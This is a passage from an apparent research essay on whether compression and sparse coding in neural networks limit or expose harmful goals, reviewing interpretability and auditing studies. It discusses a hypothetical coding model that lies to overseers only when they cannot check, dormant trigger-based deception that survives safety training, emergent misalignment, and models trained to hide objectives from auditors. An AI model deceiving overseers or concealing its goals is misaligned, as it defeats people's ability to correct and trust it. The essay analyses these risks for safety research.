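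To test whether the models use this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. He then added this skill vector to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while they played the chess program Stockfish at a weak setting.

| Model and starting position | Win rate unedited (per cent) | Win rate with skill added (per cent) | Win rate with skill subtracted (per cent) |
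|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The largest gain came in games with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that these look like games between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves until the vector changes its estimate of the players' skill.

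The chess models have to infer a player's skill, which is not a goal, because it varies from game to game. They could treat the aim of winning as fixed, like the heater's 20 degrees, since nearly every chess player wants to win. The survival thesis therefore applies best to goals that differ between the agents in the training data.

Networks also keep information that the current prediction does not seem to need. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that uses a player's rating to predict their move, including mistakes. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one. They then used probes to test for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a particular piece. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 per cent, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only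 0.57 percentage points across ratings.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. For the weakest players, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Retraining the layer only on activations for the strongest players kept most of that gain, so most of it did not depend on fitting the layer to the weakest players' activations. The model had kept the information a strong player would use, even when it predicted a blunder.

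### Information that a network needs only later

A fact can be useless for the next token and essential for the one after. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such facts. They generated data from hidden Markov models, which are small machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can hold a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. When the token x arrives, the belief η (a row of probabilities) changes to:

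η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of each move that emits x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict any part of the future.

One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on its output, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 activations at the final layer. The regression reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression was not imposing a shape on the data.

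A second machine emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. If an observer knows where each group of three bits starts, the first bit doesn't help them predict the second, but they need it to predict the third. So different belief states can give the same forecast for the next token. In the trained transformer, the distances between representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31).

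For this machine, however, no single layer contained the full belief state. The regression succeeded only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers, and it did badly on the final layer alone. Distinctions that do not affect the next token can disappear before the output. Retention therefore means useful information remains somewhere in the network while it is still needed, though not necessarily in every layer.

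These machines had between three and five hidden states. For natural language, the full belief state would need more dimensions than a transformer's activations have. Shai and colleagues therefore expect real models to compress it, but do not determine what information would be lost. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that attention also changes the ideal update, so even small transformers do not follow it exactly.

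Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the method to machines that respond to one another, which they call agents although they have only memory and reactions, not goals. A transformer that learned to predict two agents together represented its belief about each one in a separate subspace, and linear probes recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the transformer's forecast about 98 per cent of the way to the forecast implied by the new belief. These replacements did not work for every process they tried.

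Separate beliefs are also far more compact. In one experiment, five agents passed messages around a ring. Tracking them separately takes 40 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 59,048. The trained transformers stayed close to the compact version. Here the pressure to save space favours a model of individual agents, contrary to the hope that compression would keep agents' beliefs and aims out of a network.

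Hiding part of the data can also make the task harder to compress. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's actions from the training sequences of a two-agent process, the number of dimensions an ideal observer needed rose from 8 to about 22. In the trained transformers, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average.

### What language models keep and lose

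Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured compression in large language models. They scaled every activation vector to length one, compared it with a set of random directions, and assigned it softly to the nearest ones. Averaging these assignments gives a probability distribution, whose entropy measures how widely the vectors spread. They then repeated the calculation for vectors that share a label, such as the same input token, and subtracted the result from the total entropy to estimate the mutual information between the vectors and the label. They call information about the input "complexity" and information about the following text "expressivity".

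They tracked training using saved versions of the open OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 10,000 samples of web text. In the two larger models, complexity and expressivity both rose at first, then complexity fell as the training loss levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the theoretical limit.

With single-token labels, the 7-billion-parameter model lost information about the input but kept its information about the text that follows, as expected if compression is selective. With labels of three or four tokens, it lost both, so the loss included information relevant to prediction. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because preceding and following text have nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

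Most of the information in the models concerned the current token and the three before it. The larger models devoted less of it to the token itself and more to its context. Across 47 open models from six families, Conklin and colleagues compared these measures with average scores on six benchmarks:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
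| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two replies people preferred | 0.76 |

The better models carried less information about the input for each bit that helped predict the output. But the models also differ in data and training methods, so the correlations do not show that compression improved them.

Conklin and colleagues describe the models as close to optimal compression, but their measurements do not support a claim that strong. They compare the models with the line where complexity equals expressivity. The data-processing inequality prevents any representation from crossing this line, but the true bottleneck limit may lie well below it. They also had to limit the context to at most four tokens, because longer sequences rarely recur in the sample. An author's aim may emerge only over several pages, so the study does not show whether the models retained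 information about it.

### When useful information costs too much

Selectivity fails in a standard result of rate-distortion theory called reverse water-filling. Suppose a signal has several independent Gaussian components with variances σᵢ², and the distortion is squared error. The best code picks a level θ, allows an error of θ in every component with more variance than that, and drops the rest:

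Rateᵢ = ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ) if σᵢ² > θ, and 0 otherwise

With four components and a level of 0.1, this gives:

| Variance | Rate (bits) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.66 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Storing the fourth component would reduce the error, but by at most 0.055 per bit, whereas a small amount of extra capacity reduces it by about 0.14 per bit when it goes to any of the other components. The code uses 4.98 bits in total, and the fourth component gets none until the total exceeds 6.97.

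How much storing a fact reduces distortion depends on the distortion measure. Suppose the signal also contains a cue that equals 0.5 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, independent of the other components. Its variance is about 0.0025. Under squared error, even the best way of storing part of the cue reduces distortion by only about 0.037 per bit, so at a level of 0.1 the code drops it.

Now suppose that the next word is "halt" exactly when the cue is present. Without the cue, the best forecast always gives "halt" a probability of 1 per cent. This forecast loses 6.64 bits each time the word appears, and about 0.081 bits per prediction on average. Because the cue is so rare, storing it also takes only 0.081 bits on average. The information bottleneck therefore keeps the cue whenever β is above 1. If the component with a variance of 4 carries no information about the next word, the bottleneck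 drops it.

Training can combine the two measures. If earlier layers multiply the cue by ten, encoding it reduces squared error by a hundred times as much, about 3.7 per bit, so the code that previously dropped the cue will keep it.

In the bottleneck, a rarer cue takes fewer bits to store. A real network needs weights to detect the cue and a direction to represent it, and neither requirement shrinks when the cue becomes rare. A cue that decides one prediction in a million lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002 bits, so the network may never learn the cue, or may use the same capacity for something more common.

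Transformers appear to give up useful information to save dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five hidden processes at once. When the processes were independent, tracking each one separately took 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination took 242. The models used about 10. When the processes depended on one another, tracking them separately would lose information about their correlations and make predictions worse. The models still learned the lower-dimensional representation first and added dimensions only gradually, as further training lowered the loss.

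A network whose training ends early or that has too little capacity may lack facts that would improve its predictions. This fits the smallest Qwen-3 models' failure to choose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests.

### When reward replaces prediction

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, often by reinforcement learning. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the study of language models, describes this as a change of target. In the bottleneck's terms, Y changes from the next token to the responses that people prefer. Different errors then count as distortion, and information is useful if it helps the model earn reward.

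Suppose the coding model from the earlier example, which has skipped a test, earns a reward of 1 when the overseer accepts its work. The overseer accepts an honest report 60 per cent of the time. In half of all tasks, the overseer cannot check the logs. A false claim always succeeds in those tasks and always fails in the rest. If the model cannot tell which tasks those are, it does best by always being honest, for an average reward of 0.6. If it can tell, it can lie only in those tasks and earn an average of 0.8.

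Information about the logs is therefore worth 0.2 per task, so training favors a model that keeps and uses it. The information would be worth nothing if overseers always accepted honest reports. The text the model learned from earlier and any compression in its layers are the same in both cases.

Some training objectives can discard information that an agent needs to earn reward. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, analysed several popular objectives that train a representation to have high mutual information with chosen quantities. Under common assumptions, a representation could satisfy two of these objectives and still leave out something the best policy depends on. Experiments in a simulated game with visual input supported the analysis.

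Changing the training target need not erase what the model learned before. Conklin predicts in an essay that further training will push out information relevant only to continuing text. But Conklin and colleagues found that, in two model families, such training could increase the information about people's preferences while hardly changing complexity. A model may therefore keep what it inferred from ordinary text about writers' aims and beliefs, and reward can give it new uses for that knowledge.

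## What compression can rule out

Ordinary training pushes a language model to keep what it learns about writers' aims and overseers' beliefs, even if its layers compress. But compression still removes some information, and some goals might depend on it. A network cannot act on a difference it has erased or store more than it has room for. Pressure to keep representations compact might also remove strategies the network never uses, or push different networks towards the same small set of concepts. CRATE's layers also have their own limits, which are easy to mistake for limits of the compression objective.

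### Distinctions that a layer erases

Suppose layer 5 turns two different prompts into exactly the same token representations. Every later layer then computes the same vectors for both, so the network gives the same output. If one prompt comes from an overseer who can check the logs and the other from one who cannot, the network has no way to treat them differently.

The data-processing inequality extends this to partial losses. Let X be some fact about the input, Z the output of layer 5 and V the output of a later layer. If V depends on X only through Z, then:

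I(X; V) ≤ I(X; Z)

The proof splits the information that Z and V together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Z) + I(X; V | Z) = I(X; V) + I(X; Z | V)

The second term on the left is zero because V adds no information about X once Z is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; V) cannot exceed I(X; Z).

Applied to goals, the argument runs as follows:

1. To lie only when the overseer cannot check, a network has to distinguish the two situations.
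2. A compressing layer erases some distinctions.
3. Later layers cannot restore them.
4. Therefore, if a layer erases this distinction, the network cannot follow the strategy.

This argument is valid, and it proves that the strategy is impossible for a given set of weights, not just unlikely. But it is hard to show that a layer has erased the distinction, because Z has to include everything that passes from layer 5 to layer 6. If the layer sets the cue to zero in one token, another token may still carry it, and attention can copy it back.

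Skip connections also make complete erasure less likely. A skip connection adds a step's input to its output, so old information survives unless the step cancels it. CRATE has a skip connection around its attention step but none around its sparse-coding step, where everything has to pass through the ReLU. The sparse-coding step is therefore the most likely to lose information.

Later inputs can also supply the information again. A coding model that no longer retains information about whether the overseer can check the logs might use a tool to look up the overseer's permissions. V then also depends on X through the tool's output, so the inequality no longer applies.

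Ordinary language models rarely erase a difference between prompts completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer that predicts the next token almost surely gives different prompts different final vectors at the last token. They assume random starting weights, a finite vocabulary and context, and real-analytic components, which means that a power series describes each component exactly near every point.

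Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first possibility by finding weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

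The theorem does not cover CRATE, which uses ReLU. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that non-smooth activation functions can give different prompts the same representation, and ReLU is non-smooth. For instance, if the dictionary D is the identity matrix and the threshold is 0.01, tokens at (0.9, −0.3) and (0.9, −0.5) both become (0.89, 0), and a slight change to the weights would not separate them. But two whole prompts would end up with the same representation only if ReLU removed every difference between them at every token. How often this happens in trained CRATE models is an open question.

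Even when a distinction survives compression, later layers may not be able to use it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that a language model's hidden states determine a single correct input, but that computing this input efficiently is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the input one token at a time. Given the earlier tokens, their algorithm tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials.

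A later layer performs no such search. If the two overseers' prompts differ by one part in a million after compression, that may be enough to tell the prompts apart in principle but too little to affect the next step. Compression can make a cue unusable without erasing it. This limit, like exact erasure, depends on the weights, and training tends to amplify a cue that lowers the training loss.

### How much of a plan fits

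A B-bit representation can distinguish at most 2ᴮ plans. This limit holds whatever the plans are about, so it applies even if the objective does not separate harmful content from harmless content.

The coding rate R gives an estimate of B. For tokens of length 1 in 768 dimensions, with 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions each and ε² = 0.5, R is about 609 bits per token if the tokens spread evenly in all directions. But in the model that Yu and colleagues use to derive CRATE, each token lies in just one subspace, apart from noise. Specifying the subspace then takes about 3.6 bits and specifying the position within it takes 50.7, for a total of about 54 bits. In this example, the structure that CRATE's layers are designed to produce reduces a token's capacity by a factor of about 11.

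The following table compares several things that a network might store, assuming a vocabulary of 30,000 concepts and 1,000 possible actions at each step.

| Content | Size (bits) | Tokens needed at 54 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One concept to increase or reduce | 16 | 1 |
| The next action | 10 | 1 |
| An arbitrary plan of 100 actions | 997 | 19 |
| An arbitrary response to each of 1,000 situations | 9,966 | 184 |

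A single token of this kind cannot hold an arbitrary plan of 100 actions. It can easily hold a goal, because a goal can be a short pointer to a concept that the network already uses. For example, the goal "get the work accepted" does not need to include a description of what acceptance involves, because the network learned that when it was trained to predict text and stores it in its weights. A goal that is fixed in the weights takes up no room in the activations.

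A network can also carry out a plan without storing the whole plan. It can work out the next action from the present situation, take it, and repeat. At any moment it needs only the 10 bits for the next action, plus whatever it uses to choose that action.

Recomputing a plan also has limits, which a defender of the capacity argument could point to. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it may not be able to produce a plan that takes a long search. But this is a limit on computation, and it would apply equally to a network that did not compress. A language model can also get around it by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

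Some plans have to be stored because nothing in the situation determines them. If a network picks a random password and needs it later, it cannot derive it again. Likewise, a network that tells different lies to different people has to keep track of who heard which one. If the conversations are still in its context, it can use the text as a record. Otherwise it needs memory, and if that memory is small enough, it would eventually contradict itself.

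Limited capacity rules out a plan that is detailed and arbitrary, that the network cannot recompute, and that needs more bits than all the network's tokens can hold together. With 1,000 tokens at 54 bits each, the limit is about 54,000 bits.

The true figure is probably higher, because ε is a setting in the formula and adds no noise to the network. Computers typically store each entry of a token in 16 or 32 bits. The estimate also depends on the tokens' scale. If their entries have a typical size of 1, as they do after normalisation, the same formula gives about 342 bits for a token in one subspace. Turning the capacity argument into a bound for a real network would require measuring the smallest difference between tokens that the later layers can use.

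### Strategies that the network never uses

A dormant strategy would take effect only in response to a cue that never appears in training. An ideal compressor that keeps only what helps with its task would not keep such a strategy. One might therefore expect training to remove it, since it takes up space without lowering the training loss.

Training does use most of the strategy's parts, however. Text often describes inspectors, exams, audits and people who behave differently when watched, so a network that understands these things predicts text better. Compression would have to keep this knowledge even if it discarded everything useless. The part that training never uses is the link from a particular cue to a particular action.

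That link can be a rule in the weights that does not affect the activations until the cue appears. Suppose a network has a direction for the cue, and the entry along it is zero on every training token. This entry adds nothing to ZZᵀ or to the number of nonzero entries, so it changes neither the coding rates nor the sparsity penalty. Adding sparse rate reduction to the training loss would therefore not penalize the strategy. A penalty on I(X; Z), the information that the representation keeps about the training inputs, would not penalize it either.

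CRATE's ordinary training does not include such a penalty. Hu and colleagues added one in their regularisation experiments and tried five weights between 0.0001 and 1, of which 0.001 worked best. At that weight, with λ at 0.1, an extra nonzero entry would add only 0.0001 to the loss.

Removing everything unused would also conflict with CRATE's purpose. Yu and colleagues argue that representations meant for many tasks need to encode almost all the essential information about the data.

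A more promising version of the argument relies on penalizing weights. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained larger variants of CRATE with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. A weight that serves only a dormant strategy keeps shrinking, because training restores only the weights that lower the loss.

In the first phase of their training, the peak learning rate was 0.0008 and the decay setting was 0.1. At those settings, a weight with no other updates would shrink by 0.008 per cent per step, halving in about 8,700 steps and falling to about 0.03 per cent of its original size after 100,000. Weight decay could thus remove a dormant strategy that was present early in a long training run.

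Weight decay does not remove weights that a strategy shares with useful abilities, so it can remove little of a strategy built mostly from such weights. It also works slowly when the learning rate is low. Yang and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00016 in the second phase of training, at which an unused weight takes about 43,000 steps to halve. A thousand more steps would shrink it by only 1.6 per cent. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that behaviour deliberately trained to depend on a trigger could persist through later safety training.

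Calling a strategy dormant also assumes that training never rewards it. If the coding model from the earlier example gets more work accepted by lying when nobody can check, training rewards both the cue and the rule. The model then uses the strategy throughout training, so pressure to discard unused content gives no reason to expect the strategy to disappear.

### Goals built from shared concepts

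Compression might also limit a network's goals by limiting the concepts those goals can refer to. A network with limited capacity does better with one reusable direction for "tree" than with a separate pattern for each species, season and camera angle. If all networks that learn about the same world can save capacity in the same ways, they may converge on similar concepts.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a version of this idea, the natural abstractions hypothesis. His hypothesis is that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at the same high-level concepts, because these summarise the information about one part of the world that matters to other parts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve, and approach a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation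 hypothesis.

A network cannot aim at something it has no way to detect or predict, so limits on its concepts plausibly limit its goals too. Researchers dispute how far networks converge on the same concepts. But even if all networks shared the same 1,000 concepts, there would be about 1.3 billion possible goals that combine three of them, with each concept to be either increased or reduced.

Many harmful goals need only ordinary concepts. Money, control, secrecy and avoiding shutdown are useful concepts for predicting what people write and do. Representing a concept also does not determine whether a network will promote the thing it describes. A network has to represent which substances are poisonous to protect people from them, and it could use the same information to harm people.

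Shared concepts would mainly exclude goals that depend on very strange categories. One example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. A network under pressure to save space is unlikely to have a direction for grue, but it could still build the category from green, blue and a date. The goal "be honest until deployment, then lie" has a similar structure and combines ordinary concepts. By the estimate in the last table, picking out each concept takes roughly 15 bits, so a goal that joins three of them needs about 45 bits and still fits in one token.

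It is easier to defend the weaker claim that shared concepts may help training succeed. If a network has the same concept of good work as its developers, training it to do good work may be less likely to produce a goal that matches theirs only on the training examples because the concepts behind it differ.

Even then, the intended concept may have an equally natural rival. "Work that the overseer approves of" is a common and useful concept, and it may fit the training rewards better than "good work" does, because overseers sometimes approve of bad work. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied had two such rival goals, the cheese and the top-right corner.

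### Limits set by the layer's operations

Some limits on a CRATE network come from the operations in its layers. These limits would remain even if training ignored sparse rate reduction, and different operations might remove them without changing the objective. The most distinctive limit is tied attention, in which each head uses one matrix Uₖᵀ for queries, keys and values. According to *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), the language-model version of CRATE keeps this feature.

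No choice of weights lets two tokens in a single CRATE head attend mainly to each other. Tied attention makes the similarity score between two tokens symmetric. Let u₁ and u₂ be the tokens' projections into the head's subspace. Their scores with themselves are ‖u₁‖² and ‖u₂‖², and their score with each other is u₁·u₂ in both directions. If each token attended more to the other than to itself, u₁·u₂ would exceed both ‖u₁‖² and ‖u₂‖². Its square would then exceed ‖u₁‖²‖u₂‖², which contradicts the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

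Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, tested how much such tying matters by training otherwise standard transformers from scratch with either three separate projections or a single shared one. The tasks included reversing a list of digits and swapping its two halves, both of which require tokens to exchange their contents.

| Task and measure | Separate projections | One shared projection |
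|---|---|---|
| Copying a list (accuracy) | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Sorting a list (accuracy) | 0.753 | 0.671 |
| Reversing a list (accuracy) | 0.529 | 0.295 |
| Swapping the halves of a list (accuracy) | 0.524 | 0.307 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images (accuracy) | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| Classifying TinyImageNet images (accuracy) | 0.331 | 0.381 |
| Predicting text (perplexity, where lower is better) | 5.11 | 6.41 |

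Sharing the projection did not hurt performance on images, although Kayyam and colleagues trained each TinyImageNet model only once. It hurt most on the two exchange tasks, as the symmetry would suggest, but the tied networks still did much better on those tasks than the 10 per cent expected from guessing digits.

A network can get around the restriction on a single head. Suppose two tokens have projections (3, 0.2) and (3, 0.1), where the large entry makes them match and the small one is the content to exchange. When the head updates the first token, it weights that token by about 0.505 and the other by about 0.495, so the average content is about 0.15. A free output matrix W can write twice this average, 0.30, into an unused entry of the first token. That token still holds its own 0.2, and subtracting 0.2 from 0.30 recovers the other token's 0.1.

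In the text experiment, which used models with about 300 million parameters, sharing one projection across queries, keys and values raised perplexity by 25.4 per cent. Kayyam and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the loss of direction in attention. But symmetry alone cannot explain most of it, because sharing only the query and key projections also makes the scores symmetric, and that raised perplexity by just 4.9 per cent. Sharing only keys and values raised it by 3.1 per cent. When all three are shared, a head attends to tokens that resemble the current one and copies the same features it used to match them, so it may add little new information.

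Symmetry could matter for deception because a network has to represent who misleads whom. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) argues that a symmetric operator cannot represent directed relations, such as the one between an agent and an object. This is true of the operator alone, but the rest of the network can supply direction. Tokens carry information about their positions, and in a language model each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A network can therefore mark "Alice" as the deceiver and "Bob" as the deceived in their own vectors, even if the similarity score between the two tokens is the same in both directions.

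The sparse-coding step also has limits, which depend on what training does to the dictionary. If the directions in D are exactly perpendicular and η is 0.1, the step computes 0.9Z′ + 0.1DᵀZ′ before it subtracts the threshold and applies the ReLU. The step then cannot make a token's vector longer, so it cannot strengthen a faint cue that is alone in its token.

When D's directions are not perpendicular, a faint cue can produce a strong entry. Suppose a token is (0.05, 0) and D has a single nonzero entry, a 100 in the first row and second column. With η and λ both at 0.1, the sparse-coding step turns the token into (0.04, 0.49). The derivation of CRATE assumes that D's directions are nearly perpendicular, but the training loss does not require it.

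The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that standard transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, provided that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Researchers have extended this result to several more efficient designs. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (2023) shows that a single attention layer with one head is enough if a feed-forward layer comes before it.

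No published theorem appears to settle whether CRATE has the same property. A proof for standard transformers does not automatically carry over, because it may rely on queries, keys or feed-forward weights that CRATE's layers cannot reproduce. If a similar theorem did hold for CRATE, a large enough CRATE network could approximate any behaviour of this kind, including one that pursues a harmful goal. The theorem would not show that training is likely to find the necessary weights. If it did not hold, ruling out a particular goal would still require showing that CRATE cannot approximate the functions that goal requires.

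CRATE's designers have already loosened some of these limits to improve its performance. Yang and colleagues suspected that the original square dictionary "may limit its expressiveness", since the perceptron in an ordinary transformer has eight times as many parameters as CRATE's sparse-coding step. Their variant, CRATE-α, makes three changes to that step:

| Change | Gain in ImageNet accuracy (percentage points) |
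|---|---|
| A dictionary with four times as many directions as the token has dimensions | 5.3 |
| A separate dictionary for converting the sparse code back into a token | 2.0 |
| A skip connection around the step | 0.7 |

Together, these changes raised accuracy from 68.5 to 76.5 per cent. They also weaken the arguments for a constraint. The skip connection lets information bypass the ReLU, so the step is less likely to erase a distinction. As Buchanan and colleagues explain, the nonlinear part of CRATE-α's layer produces a denoised version of its input instead of the sparse code, so the tokens that reach the next layer need not be sparse.

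Yang and colleagues report language-modelling validation losses of 3.37 for a CRATE model with 60 million parameters, 3.14 for a CRATE-α model with 120 million, and 2.85 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million. The perplexity of the CRATE-α model is about 34 per cent higher than that of GPT-2, but the CRATE-α model had completed only 55 per cent of its planned training, so its final loss might have been lower. A model that predicts text less well may also be worse at planning and deception, but it would be worse at harmless tasks for the same reason.

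## Whether sparse coding limits content or only makes it easier to inspect

Even if sparse coding excludes almost no goals, it might make them easier to see, as with the single entry for the overseer's logs in the earlier example. How well this works depends on which part of the system is sparse, and researchers use the word for different arrangements.

### Where the zeros are

CRATE makes activations sparse by setting many of a token's entries to zero in each layer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a stricter network of this type. For each token, each layer's perceptron computes 8,192 neuron activations, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK.

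Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the weights sparse instead. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others. They also limited the activations, but more mildly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

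A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network as it is. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sparse code f and then rebuilds x from the code:

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to lower the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions penalise nonzero entries of f instead of using TopK. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the original network's activation space. The code f usually has many more entries than x.

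| What is sparse | What this assumes | Content it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, by design | Each token needs only a few of a layer's units | Variables that stay active on every token |
| Weights, by design | Each unit needs only a few inputs and outputs | Variables that depend on many weak hints |
| A code fitted afterwards | A few directions from a dictionary add up to the activations | Rare variables, and anything the sum leaves out |

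None of these weaknesses rules out a goal entirely. There are about 2⁸⁹ ways to choose eight active neurons from 8,192. A flag for "this is a test" that stays on at every token would take up one of the eight places, but the other seven could still vary in about 2⁷⁹ ways. A neuron with five inputs cannot combine 25 weak hints directly, but five such neurons can each combine five hints and pass their results to a sixth, using 30 weights and an extra layer.

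A sparse autoencoder may miss a rare variable because leaving it out adds little squared error, as with the rare cue in the rate-distortion example. A cue that occurs once in a billion tokens will probably not appear in a training set of 100 million tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues' training procedure has a similar bias. Every 1,000 steps, it resets any neuron that is active on fewer than five tokens in a million, which makes it hard for the network to keep a neuron for a very rare cue. This limit comes from the rule for reviving idle neurons, not from sparsity itself. The network could still represent the cue with an unusual combination of neurons that are often active.

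### Deception and malice in fitted codes

Sparse codes fitted to ordinary language models contain content that worries overseers. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at OpenAI later tested what such features do.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jan Betley and colleagues' discovery that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

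To find out what had changed, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the activations in GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, and selected 1,000 features with large increases. They then added each selected feature's direction to the model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious or encouraged crime. They were left with ten features that strongly controlled the behaviour.

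A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It represents someone else's character when the model reads a novel, but after the extra training it shapes the model's own answers. An inspector who sees only that the feature is active cannot tell whether it represents someone else's character or is shaping the model's answers. The feature also represents a type of character, which is less specific than a goal. Adding it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, and Wang and colleagues did not show that it was part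 of a plan to deceive anyone.

The feature did give early warning of misalignment. In training sets that mixed correct and incorrect examples, its activation rose substantially once 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, but the models' answers became measurably misaligned only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, although such models deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often in other tests.

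These results show that a sparse code can represent malicious characters and that inspectors can sometimes use it to find them. But Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could trigger it with a fixed set of prompts, and had a copy of the model from just before the change. When they ranked features using the training examples instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still in the top 100. They did not test whether someone unaware of the misbehaviour could identify those four features as its cause.

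### Searching without knowing what to look for

Real auditors may have no description of the problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic audited a language model with a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adapted some of the techniques from that audit and applied them to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary transformer. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty in international politics, or opposition to AI regulation.

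Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in 16 sessions with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each session. A session counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (per cent) |
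|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a second model | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with prompts from a second model | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools required no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, however Sheshadri and colleagues had taught the behaviour or trained the model to hide it.

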